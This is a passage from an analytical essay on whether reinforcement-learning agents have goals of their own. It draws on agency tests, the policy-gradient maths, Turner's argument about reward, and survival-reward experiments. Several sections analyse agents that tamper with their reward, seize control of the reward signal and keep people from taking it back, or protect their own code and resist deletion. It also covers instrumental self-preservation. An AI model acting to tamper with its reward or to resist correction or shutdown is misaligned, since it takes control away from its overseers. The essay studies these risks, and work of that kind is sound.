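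| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The fourth path counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route to it was unlikely without a goal. Whether the fifth does depends on what the observer is willing to call an agent. Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Without that allowance, the agent score would have been 92.14 and the path would have counted as a device's.

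The method doesn't require the system to plan. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

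On an open grid, the forager might be classified as a device, since "move towards red" is a short rule. If it regularly turned away from a berry to get around a wall, the agent explanation would fit its behaviour better. But we can't use Bayes' rule to choose between the four descriptions of its goal, since they predict the same moves on the training grid.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

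In their example, a mouse on an icy three-square grid can choose to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it will switch. The experimenter can change each part of the set-up and record which changes alter the mouse's policy. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variable is a decision and which one the decision serves.

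The forager, a Q-learner, fails this test once its policy is frozen. If someone rewired the controls so that "left" moved it right, it would carry on as before and walk away from its food. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is in general not an agent, because it can't adapt once its parameters are fixed. They count the whole training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. Butlin, by contrast, counts the frozen policy as an agent because of its past training. DeepMind's agent with a large memory is probably an exception to Kenton and colleagues' claim, because it adjusts to unfamiliar tasks without any change to its parameters.

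This gives the designer objection little support, even though it moves the goal out of the policy and into the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat. If the heater worked differently, the thermostat would be different too, but only because its human designers would have noticed and changed the design. A forager in training would adapt without its designer's help.

The method can also find more goals than expected. Many reinforcement learners contain a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, which uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' analysis treats these as two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. A single agent appears only in a coarser diagram that leaves out the inner parts.

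Whether the mouse counts as an agent also depends on how the researcher draws the diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the mouse counts as one when the model includes separate variables for the rules governing its behaviour and surroundings, and doesn't when the model leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. The paper removes this arbitrary choice by proposing a graded measure based on how well the assumption of a goal predicts behaviour.

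### Staying alive as the source of goals

Some philosophers and biologists reject the starting point of all these accounts. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a living thing differs from a machine because it has to keep replacing the matter it is made of. Unlike a stone, which can persist without doing anything, a living thing survives only by continuing to do this, so its own continuation matters to it.

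On these accounts, pursuing a goal implies a standard by which things can go well or badly for the agent. If someone else sets the standard, as a programmer does with a reward, it measures how well the agent serves that person. A system that must act to continue existing already has a standard that nobody assigned, because some of its actions sustain it and others destroy it. This standard would disappear if the system's existence were guaranteed whatever it did, so on this view an agent can have goals only if it is at real risk of ceasing to exist.

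Being at risk is not enough to give a system its own goals, since a vase on the edge of a shelf is at risk too. Mossio and Bich (2014) describe an organism as a network of interdependent parts whose activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, likewise bases a system's identity on a kind of organisational closure, and its agency on regulating its interactions with its surroundings. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, similarly require artificial systems to generate their own identity and actively keep themselves viable. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms aren't agents because they don't manufacture themselves.

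Hamidi and Deacon argue from physics that a formal theory of agency must start with a body that has a stake in its own survival. Any organised body left alone drifts towards equilibrium, which for an organism means death, and it has to spend energy to avoid that state. In their view, evolution can't explain agency, because natural selection needs things that already maintain and copy themselves. They consider the stake necessary for agency but admit that it isn't enough to explain human agency.

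On a self-maintenance account, the forager has no goals of its own, however good it is at finding berries. Eating gives it energy, and energy lets it reach more food, which is a little like self-maintenance. But the berries don't rebuild its eyes, legs or network. Its "energy" is a number that the programmer decided to subtract from, and its parts don't depend on one another as an animal's heart and lungs do.

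### Whether anything is at stake in a simulated death

The same reasoning leads to an objection to every experiment with simulated survival. For the policy, starving is closer to losing a game than to dying, because its parameters are still there after the forager starves, and the training algorithm may even use the starvation to improve them.

One reply is to make the loss permanent by erasing the parameters of any forager that starves. Something then does cease to exist, but the forager is still more like the vase than like an animal, because it does nothing to produce or repair what keeps it in existence. The computer's owner pays for the electricity whether or not the forager eats.

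A more ambitious reply would simulate the body as well, so that the forager had to rebuild its controller's decaying parts from what it ate. Whether this is enough depends on whether a simulation can produce real survival, as a computer can produce a real game of chess, or can only represent it, as it does with rain. If self-maintenance is a form of organisation, as Mossio and Bich hold, it could perhaps exist in a program, although they are writing about biological systems. If it has to be a physical struggle against equilibrium, as Hamidi and Deacon argue, it couldn't, because the processor would use energy and give off heat whether the simulated body thrived or fell apart. A robot that had to find its own power and repair itself would come closer, and researchers have already tested simpler agents that must keep internal quantities within limits.

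One can also deny that goals need this kind of stake. A parent who dies to save a child pursues a goal that doesn't serve the parent's own survival. Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that only a creature with something to lose could have come to care about a child, but even if caring began that way, it doesn't follow that each goal has to serve survival.

Some work in the same tradition also loosens the connection. Di Paolo asks whether habits might be self-sustaining identities in addition to the organism's own. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama locate goals and errors in how patterns of perceiving and moving depend on one another, so that failure is a breakdown in coordination. A simulated forager's habits might support each other in this way, though in an ordinary Q-learner they depend mostly on the reward.

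The simulated-death objection is strong against the claim that anything matters to the forager, but much weaker against the claim that the forager has a learned goal. A robot forager with a draining battery and a simulated one with a falling energy value might run the same policy and respond to a blue berry in the same way. Knowing that only the robot could really die would not help anyone predict what either would do.

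Dung handles these disagreements by scoring systems on five dimensions rather than looking for a single dividing line. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the world without help), planning, and acting for reasons. The Q-learning forager would have some goal-directedness, and more if it planned with a model. It would have a fair amount of autonomy, because it moves without prompting and learns most of what it does. Its efficacy would be low, since it affects only a virtual world, but for Dung this reduces its agency without ruling it out. It would have minimal planning ability, because it has learned to take steps that lead to reward later, and it couldn't act for reasons.

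Of the five, autonomy comes closest to the question of whose goal it is. In Dung's sense, a highly autonomous system can develop new goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Taken literally, this means a forager that came to chase red stones would be showing autonomy, but one that learned to seek food, as its designer had hoped, would not. This is an odd measure of autonomy because it counts a training failure as a sign of independence, and because a child can grow up to share her parents' values and still become her own person.

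### Where the first goal comes from

The reply from origins depends on the idea that a learner can develop its own goals even though something else gave it its starting point. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a problem with explaining how this happens. People seem to acquire new terminal goals, such as proving a theorem or treating others fairly, and the natural explanation is that they learn them. But on the reinforcement learning view, learning needs a target that determines what counts as improvement, and a terminal goal was supposed to be that target. If people need an earlier terminal goal to learn each new one, the explanation leads to a regress.

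The regress could stop at innate rewards, such as those from food and sex, but de Font-Reaulx objects that science and love would then be mere means of getting those rewards. The best possible life would also consist of pressing a button that produced the reward signals directly, and people generally regard pressing such a button as a malfunction.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the signal from the target, treating reward signals as evidence about an underlying quantity, "basic value", that the mind tries to estimate and increase. Similarly, the brain uses signals from the retina to judge distance, but it isn't trying to perceive the retina. Someone who wants a doughnut, then reads that it contains 600 calories, may want it less without having tasted it. Their estimate of the doughnut's basic value changes while the target stays the same. A forager built this way would treat its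 counter as evidence, so if it found a switch that raised the counter without a berry, it would have no reason to press it, much as someone who wants to know how hot it is has no reason to hold a match to the thermometer.

The ordinary forager isn't built this way, and it suggests a simpler way out of the regress. The regress arises only if the learner must already pursue the target that guides its learning. Reward guides the learning algorithm, but the policy doesn't have to want reward, or anything else, when training begins. If it later learns a goal, that goal can be the agent's first. This doesn't settle which goal will form.

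Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), treats the reward function as what the agent seeks for its own sake, and argues that this prevents the agent from being responsible for its acts. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes might choose grapes by accident, or because it is mistaken about the consequences. But if it knows the consequences and makes no errors, it can only choose cheese. It can't learn a different reward function either, because the reward function determines what counts as learning. An agent with a bad reward function therefore can't change it, and Sripada concludes that blaming the agent would be inappropriate.

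Sripada considers whether several changes to the agent or its world would solve the problem. A larger world would give the agent more options but leave its priorities the same, and randomness would only make it less predictable. The agent could learn which reward function to adopt, but only by using a higher-order reward function that was itself fixed in advance. The aim "do whatever morality requires" would help only those agents lucky enough to be given it, since others might start with "do whatever your selfish interests require".

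One suggestion is that agents with different initial rewards might converge on the right aims, just as people with very different initial beliefs can converge on the truth if they see enough evidence. Sripada answers that this comparison matches up the wrong parts. On this view, the agent's changing value estimates correspond to beliefs, while its fixed reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which beliefs improve.

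Sripada says the conclusion is the same whether a designer or biology fixed the reward, so humans aren't truly responsible either if they are reinforcement learners. The argument also shows that an agent can own a goal without being responsible for it, since the cheese-seeker really does seek cheese and, if Sripada is right, still isn't to blame for it.

But the argument relies on a strong version of the designer objection's second premise. Suppose a well-fed forager leaves a berry for a starving neighbour, knowing that it will lose a reward by doing so. By Sripada's standard it has made an error, because acting competently means choosing the action that the reward function ranks highest. That standard suits an agent that consults its reward function and maximises it. A trained network, however, might have learned to share in an earlier environment where sharing was rewarded. Its current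 reward function would not stop it from sharing now, although further training might. As Sripada says, whether humans consult and maximise a reward function is an open empirical question.

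## Mathematical analysis of what reward does to a learner

The designer objection and Sripada's argument both rely on the claim that a competent agent does whatever earns it the most reward. Training changes an agent's parameters rather than directly giving it the aim of maximizing reward, and the formula for those changes shows how reward affects the parameters.

### Where reward enters the update

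*Policy-gradient* methods are model-free algorithms that adjust the policy's probabilities directly, whereas Q-learning adjusts estimates of future return. Suppose at first that an episode lasts for a single action. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, and R(a) the reward for taking it. The average reward, summing over all the actions, is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

The algorithm moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇J. The parameters affect the probabilities but not the rewards, which come from outside the policy, so

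∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

This formula requires the reward for every action, including actions the agent has never tried. A standard identity, ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), gets round the problem:

∇J = Σ π(a) [R(a) ∇log π(a)]

The right-hand side is the average of the bracket over the actions that the policy itself chooses. The algorithm can therefore let the agent act once, see what reward arrives, and use the bracket for that action as an estimate. If θ stands for the parameters and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, the update is

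θ ← θ + α R(a) ∇log π(a)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the reward multiplies it. A large reward produces a large change, a reward of 0 produces none, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

Longer episodes work the same way. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because the policy's parameters don't affect them. With no discounting, each action then gets its own update, multiplied by the return from that action onwards.

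Suppose the forager is at a junction and can go left or right. It has a numerical preference for each direction, x for left and y for right, and both are 0. The *softmax* rule turns preferences into probabilities:

π(left) = exp(x) / [exp(x) + exp(y)] = 0.50

The forager goes left and finds a berry, which earns a reward of 1. The gradient of log π(left) is 1 − π(left) = 0.5 with respect to x and −π(right) = −0.5 with respect to y. With a learning rate of 1, x rises to 0.5 and y falls to −0.5. The probability of going left is now exp(0.5) / [exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)], or about 0.73. If the forager goes left and finds a berry again, the probability rises to about 0.82.

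Reward appeared only once in this calculation, as a multiplier in the learning algorithm. The policy consists of two preferences and a rule for converting them into probabilities, and nothing in it represents reward. The forager would have learned the same thing if it could not see its counter.

What the agent learns also depends heavily on which actions it happens to try. Under the softmax rule, an action's preference changes by an average of α π(a) [R(a) − J] per step. Suppose the forager has a third option, a hidden switch that pays 100, but presses it only once in a million steps. It divides the remaining steps evenly between a berry that pays 1 and a stone that pays 0. The average change in preference is about 0.0001 for the switch and 0.25 for the berry, which is 2,500 times as large. The switch's preference barely changes until the first press, which would raise it by nearly 100 and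 make the forager press the switch almost every time. If training ends before that press, the reward of 100 has no effect on what the forager learns.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for people who train language models, describes a similar case. A model can earn some reward for a correct answer and some for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are too hard, it learns to produce boxed wrong answers. The model sometimes boxes an answer by chance, and training makes boxing more common. It never produces a correct answer, so the reward for correctness has nothing to reinforce. The book describes this as the model chasing whichever reward is within reach, but the update explains the behavior without assuming that the model pursues reward.

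### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) builds a general argument on this mechanism. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The forager would be one if it consistently preferred switches that raise its counter to berries that the counter doesn't register. This definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward, whereas reward-seeking also requires beliefs about what is rewarded.

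Turner argues that large networks trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward for its own sake. In one example, a trainer presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the agent's network was computing when it acted, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The agent may later learn that the button changes it, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed. Turner also answers the objection that the agent could have had such thoughts early on and been rewarded for them. In a blue room, it could equally have had thoughts about making the wall blue, and nobody expects it to end up caring about that.

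The fact that training selects for high reward does not show that it produces agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce animals that primarily pursue fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in the room. The four descriptions of the forager are another example.

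Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, but Turner objects that these proofs depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world. If the conditions held for people, a person's learning process would eventually force them to cross the world for a highly rewarding drug they had never tried. An agent in the real world that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

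That answer is good for a robot but weaker for an agent in a simulation, which can restart after it dies. On a small enough grid, a forager could try every action on every square many times and learn which is best. Even then, the guarantee would cover only that grid and would not determine how the forager responds to a blue berry.

Turner also argues that an agent that already cared about clearing rubbish, and understood its own training, would avoid the button because pressing it would make the agent care about buttons instead. Jacob Cannell, commenting on the essay, replies that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change it could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it unless something else held it back. Turner answers that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. Turner's argument requires an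 agent with a settled goal and some knowledge of how training works, so it hardly applies to the forager, which has no knowledge that its parameters are being changed.

Turner's conclusion is less sweeping than the title suggests, since Turner allows that reward might become a secondary value and can be an agent's main target in some cases. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which is essentially the update derived above, and PPO, a widely used variant that keeps each change to the policy small. For these methods, the mathematics establishes that a policy can earn reward without representing it, but can't rule out that some policies will come to represent it.

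### Agents that model their reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that such policies should be expected. An agent that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first approach. Steve Byrnes answered that exploration is never complete. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Byrnes countered that a strong correlation in the agent's first examples might be enough. The agent could then come to want reward, task completion or both, and if it wanted to complete the task, it might avoid experiences that would change that goal.

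When people give the rewards, the match is probably never perfect. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that an agent could almost always do slightly better by working out what will please its raters. Byrnes accepted this but thought other influences on training could outweigh a small advantage. But game worlds such as XLand often meet Christiano's condition, and an agent then gains nothing by reasoning about reward.

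Some game worlds make information about reward useful. Suppose that red and blue berries are equally nourishing but only one colour gives reward in each episode, and the forager can find out which only by watching its counter. If it eats 20 berries per episode, a policy that ignores the counter will earn 10 on average. A policy with a memory can eat one berry, check the counter, and switch colours if necessary. It will average 19.5, earning 20 half the time and 19 the other half. Policy-gradient training can favour the second policy even though reward is only a multiplier in the update. After training, with its parameters frozen, the policy would still switch to whichever colour gave reward.

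A model-free algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward, but the agent may still not want the counter to be high. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the counter could be only evidence about which berries to eat, not the agent's target. An experimenter could test this by adding a switch that raises the counter without the agent eating a berry.

Planning programs are a clearer exception to Turner's argument. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game, favouring moves that lead to positions with high estimated results, with a bonus for moves it has explored less. Its successor MuZero does much the same without access to the rules, using a learned model that predicts rewards and values. Both literally search for a high predicted return, because changing the prediction would immediately change the chosen move. Dreamer, another model-based program, trains its policy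 on episodes and rewards generated by a learned model. The finished policy acts without searching, so it is closer to the kind Turner describes.

Even a planner may pursue something other than reward. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, notes that sophisticated plans generally consult a learned value function rather than the true reward. Training makes the value function approximate the reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones, and an inventive plan is likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose a planning forager has learned to assign high value to anything red. It will plan a clever route to a red stone and receive no reward. If training continues, the missing reward will correct its estimate. If training has stopped, it may go on searching efficiently for red stones, because it maximises predicted reward and its prediction is based on redness.

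Conversely, some networks trained by model-free methods may belong with the planners.

### Agents defined as reward maximisers

Other theorists begin by defining an agent as a maximiser, then work out what it would do. They usually start with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable environment that fits its experience so far, with more weight on simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

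*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four agents of this kind a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. In a second set-up, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box | How it treats threats to its code |
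|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward it observes | Sets its reward to the maximum | Protects its code; in a simplified case, acts exactly like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself observations that satisfy the goal | Depends on the goal; may first make itself safe and then use the box, or may pursue the goal in the real world |
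| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Protects its code, but learning about threats causes prediction errors |
| Knowledge-seeking | Hypotheses about the world ruled out | Avoids using it consistently, since its own output teaches it nothing about the world | Protects its code in order to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it |

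If the first agent expects an average reward of r per step without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box by the time its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that is about 67%. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value it places on a goal. If it can fake success in 3 steps and real success would take 10, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

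Ring and Orseau's result about survival is the most relevant to simulated worlds. In their simplified case, the environment can replace the agent's code with a simpleton that makes the box output zeros. As long as its code is intact, the agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so all it has left to do is protect that code. Nobody has to reward survival or train the agent on examples of death. Unlike the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, it only has to falsify the reward, so it can keep its view of the world and watch for danger.

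Seeking only to survive can make an agent less competent. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival-seeking agent's code for one step whenever it tries a certain action. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being deleted, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

Ring and Orseau call their results statements supported by arguments rather than theorems, although they give proofs where they can. The arguments are mostly convincing for the agents described. But the first agent seeks reward because it is defined to, and the goal-seeking agent fools itself because its goal concerns its observations rather than the world itself. The arguments don't establish whether training would ever produce either agent, and Turner denies that AIXI is the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

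### When a learner would take control of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to work out when an advanced agent would interfere with its own reward. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation could prove it wrong.

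The forager could hypothesize that its reward depends on eating berries, which the counter only records, or that it depends on the counter's reading itself. Both hypotheses fit every training episode. The forager can test them by pressing a switch that raises the counter, if it finds one. If reward follows the counter's reading, pressing the switch produces reward, which supports the second hypothesis. An agent that plans for the long term then has a reason to control the counter and to stop anyone from taking it back.

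The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts.
4. Experiments that could separate the two hypotheses are possible and cheap.
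5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first assumption is stronger than it seems. It includes the agent's hypotheses about where reward comes from, and the argument needs an agent that uses them to decide what to aim for. Turner's rubbish-clearing agent could represent exactly where its rewards come from and still aim only to clear rubbish. The colour-switching forager fits the argument better because it has to use reward as information about what to do next.

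Most game worlds probably fail the third assumption as well. For an agent that has seen nothing but chessboards, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer that simulates chess and stores the score in its memory. An XLand agent doesn't receive its reward as an observation, and the machinery that calculates the reward is outside the world it explores. An agent that might come across that machinery in the physical world would be much more likely to take the second hypothesis seriously.

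Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, including imitation of people, risk aversion and *myopia*, in which an agent cares only about the near future. A myopic agent may lose more reward by experimenting than it can regain in that time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward, and describes design principles that remove that goal. For example, a planner that judges imagined futures by its present reward function gains nothing from rewriting that function, since a future with altered rewards and no berries would score badly. So even a planner that explicitly searches for high reward need not tamper with it, provided the planner scores the future world rather than the signal it will receive there.

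### The reward hypothesis

Much of the confusion between a reward and an agent's goal comes from Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Hamidi and Deacon describe it as reinforcement learning's theory of what a goal is, and the closest thing the standard formalism has to a theory of the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) includes the hypothesis among its dogmas, and also quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook as saying that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The textbook's claim is about what agents do, whereas the hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express.

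*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions for the first claim. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over possible histories of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
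- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third prospect doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

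The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. With the fifth, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with history h takes the familiar form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t) its discount.

Some ordinary goals break these rules. Suppose a designer wants as many berries as possible while keeping the risk of starvation at or below 10%. A safe plan yields 4 berries, and a plan with a 20% risk yields 10 on average, so the designer must choose the safe one. Now suppose each plan has only a 50% chance of going ahead, and otherwise the forager stays safely at home with nothing. The risky plan now carries a 10% risk and yields 5 berries on average, against 2 for the safe plan, so the designer must prefer the risky one. This reversal violates independence, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that constraints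 can violate continuity too.

A goal such as "turn the opposite way at the second junction from the first" breaks the fifth axiom, because the first turn reverses the preference between the later turns, and multiplying by a positive factor can't reverse a preference. Designers can repair this case by letting the reward depend on a record of the first turn. Abel and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty with completeness. Some people think that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared, but representing both with a single number requires comparing them.

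Even if the designer's goal satisfies all five axioms, so that some reward function expresses it perfectly, that doesn't put the goal into the policy. The theorem is about how a reward function ranks prospects, including ones that never occur in training. The update receives only the rewards for steps the agent takes. For example, a designer might assign 1 to blue berries and 0 to red stones, but no training step on a grid of red berries would use those values. If the designer swapped them, the reward function would express a different goal, yet an otherwise identical training run would produce exactly the same network parameters, so the policy can't have acquired both goals.

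### Rewards that mix means with ends

The reward may not match the designer's goal, because people often reward means along with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can go in an example with only three states. From a waiting state, worth 0, an agent that tries to move has a small probability of reaching a stepping stone, worth −1. It can stay there indefinitely or go on to the real goal, worth a large reward M, which sends it back to the waiting state.

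Suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 100 at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer values the stepping stone as a sign of progress and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. The full cycle would earn 1.03 per step, but an agent that stayed on the stepping stone would earn 5 per step. A reward maximiser would stay there forever and score −1 per step by the designer's real standard, the worst possible result.

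Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight mixture of reward and value has this effect if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. The danger arises when the real goal is hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. Rewarding the means to a goal can be useful elsewhere, as the penalty for thirst was in Singh and colleagues' food-and-water experiment.

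Mixtures of this kind also arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. In a common method, people choose between two clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they pick the one with more reward. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with comparisons between single steps, the method can learn the value function instead of the reward. The learned reward then gives every promising position value as an end in itself.

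Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. On the policy-gradient account, actions that kept the agent on the top rung would go on earning reward and becoming more likely. This explains the behavior without assuming that the agent wanted to be on the ladder or wanted the learned reward, though both descriptions fit.

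Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to survival. Suppose a designer only wants an agent to shut itself down, but the learned reward also gives credit for steps towards shutting down. An agent that maximised this reward might keep taking such steps without ever finishing, because shutting down would end the reward. It would seem determined to stay alive, even though training had never put it under any pressure to survive.

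## Experiments with agents that must keep themselves alive

Researchers have also put agents under survival pressure on purpose. They can let death cut off the agent's reward, reward the agent for staying alive, or give it a simulated body and reward it for meeting that body's needs. These arrangements favour survival to different degrees, and under some rewards an agent maximizes its total reward by dying.

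### When death ends the reward

Suppose the forager receives a reward of r at every step while it is alive, and survives each step with probability p. It is certain of the first reward, has probability p of living to get the second, p² of getting the third, and so on. With a discount factor of γ, the value of being alive is

V = r + γp r + (γp)² r + … = r / (1 − γp)

If r is 1 and γ is 0.99, V is about 50 when p is 0.99 and about 17 when p is 0.95. Death has a value of 0 because no more reward arrives, so a forager in the safer world loses about three times as much by dying.

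The formula also gives the extra reward that would justify the forager risking its life. In the safer world, everything after the current step is worth about 50, so a shortcut that adds a 10% risk of death reduces expected later reward by about 5. A forager that maximised its return would take the shortcut only if it brought more than 5 in extra reward. Its self-preservation would be instrumental, because it would protect itself only as far as later rewards made this worthwhile.

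If r is negative, the preference reverses. Designers often subtract a little reward at each step so that the agent will hurry. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and the forager finds a berry every five steps, which is just enough to live on. Its average reward is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per step. With p at 0.99, its life is worth about −5, and starving early is the better outcome. If it found a berry every two steps, its average reward would be +0.2 per step and its life would be worth about 10.

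If agents cannot die, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. If they can die, a positive constant favours long lives and a negative one favours short lives. Theorists who studied AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser, found that shifting its rewards in this way could turn it from an agent that seeks its own death into one that puts its survival above everything else.

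All this describes what a maximiser would do, but training may not produce one. One team tried to get an agent to learn survival skills as a by-product of collecting items in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, build things and face monsters at night. The team started with a network that had learned to play from videos of human players and had then learned to make a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. They trained it further by giving it 1 point for common items such as wood, 5 for items such as coal and 25 for rare ones. They gave no reward for eating, building shelters or avoiding damage, but an agent that lived longer could collect more items.

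The agent gathered items well but kept dying of hunger or in attacks at night, even though it had a strong instrumental reason to stay alive. The researchers concluded that the link between hoarding and survival was too indirect for the agent to discover. As with the hidden switch, training can't reinforce building a shelter if the agent never builds one. The network had also specialised in pickaxes earlier, which may have narrowed what it tried.

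### Reward for staying alive

The same team had more success when they included survival in the reward. A second Minecraft agent received 0.0002 for each step it was alive, 2 for each new patch of ground it visited and 100 for each new type of landscape. It lost 2 for every point of damage and 300 for dying. It learned to explore while avoiding monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently by day and by night. The team started 70% of episodes at night, because agents that died in the dark would otherwise have restarted in daylight and had too little practice at surviving the night.

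The bonus for being alive can't have contributed much to the agent's caution around monsters. The agent would have to live for 10,000 steps to earn as much as it got from one new patch of ground, and for 1.5 million steps to offset the penalty for one death. The caution probably came from the penalties for damage and death, and from the exploration that death would cut short. A monster could cause all three at once, so we can't tell from the caution which of them, if any, the agent was trying to avoid.

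Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objects to hand-picked numbers like these because they don't guarantee that the agent will learn to survive. Yoshida derives a reward from survival itself, namely the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step:

rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1 | situation at t)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving a whole sequence of situations, and reinforcement learning algorithms maximise sums of this kind. Yoshida proves that raising the average of this sum raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the agent's overall chance of survival.

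A probability is never above 1, so this reward is never above 0 and acts as a penalty for being in danger. Unlike other negative rewards, it does not make an early death attractive, because an agent can only hasten its death by entering a situation in which it is likely to die, where the penalty is large. A safer life therefore always scores higher. If r in the formula for V is replaced by log p, with γ still at 0.99, V is −0.5 when p is 0.99, −0.9 when p is 0.95 and −1.4 when p is 0.5.

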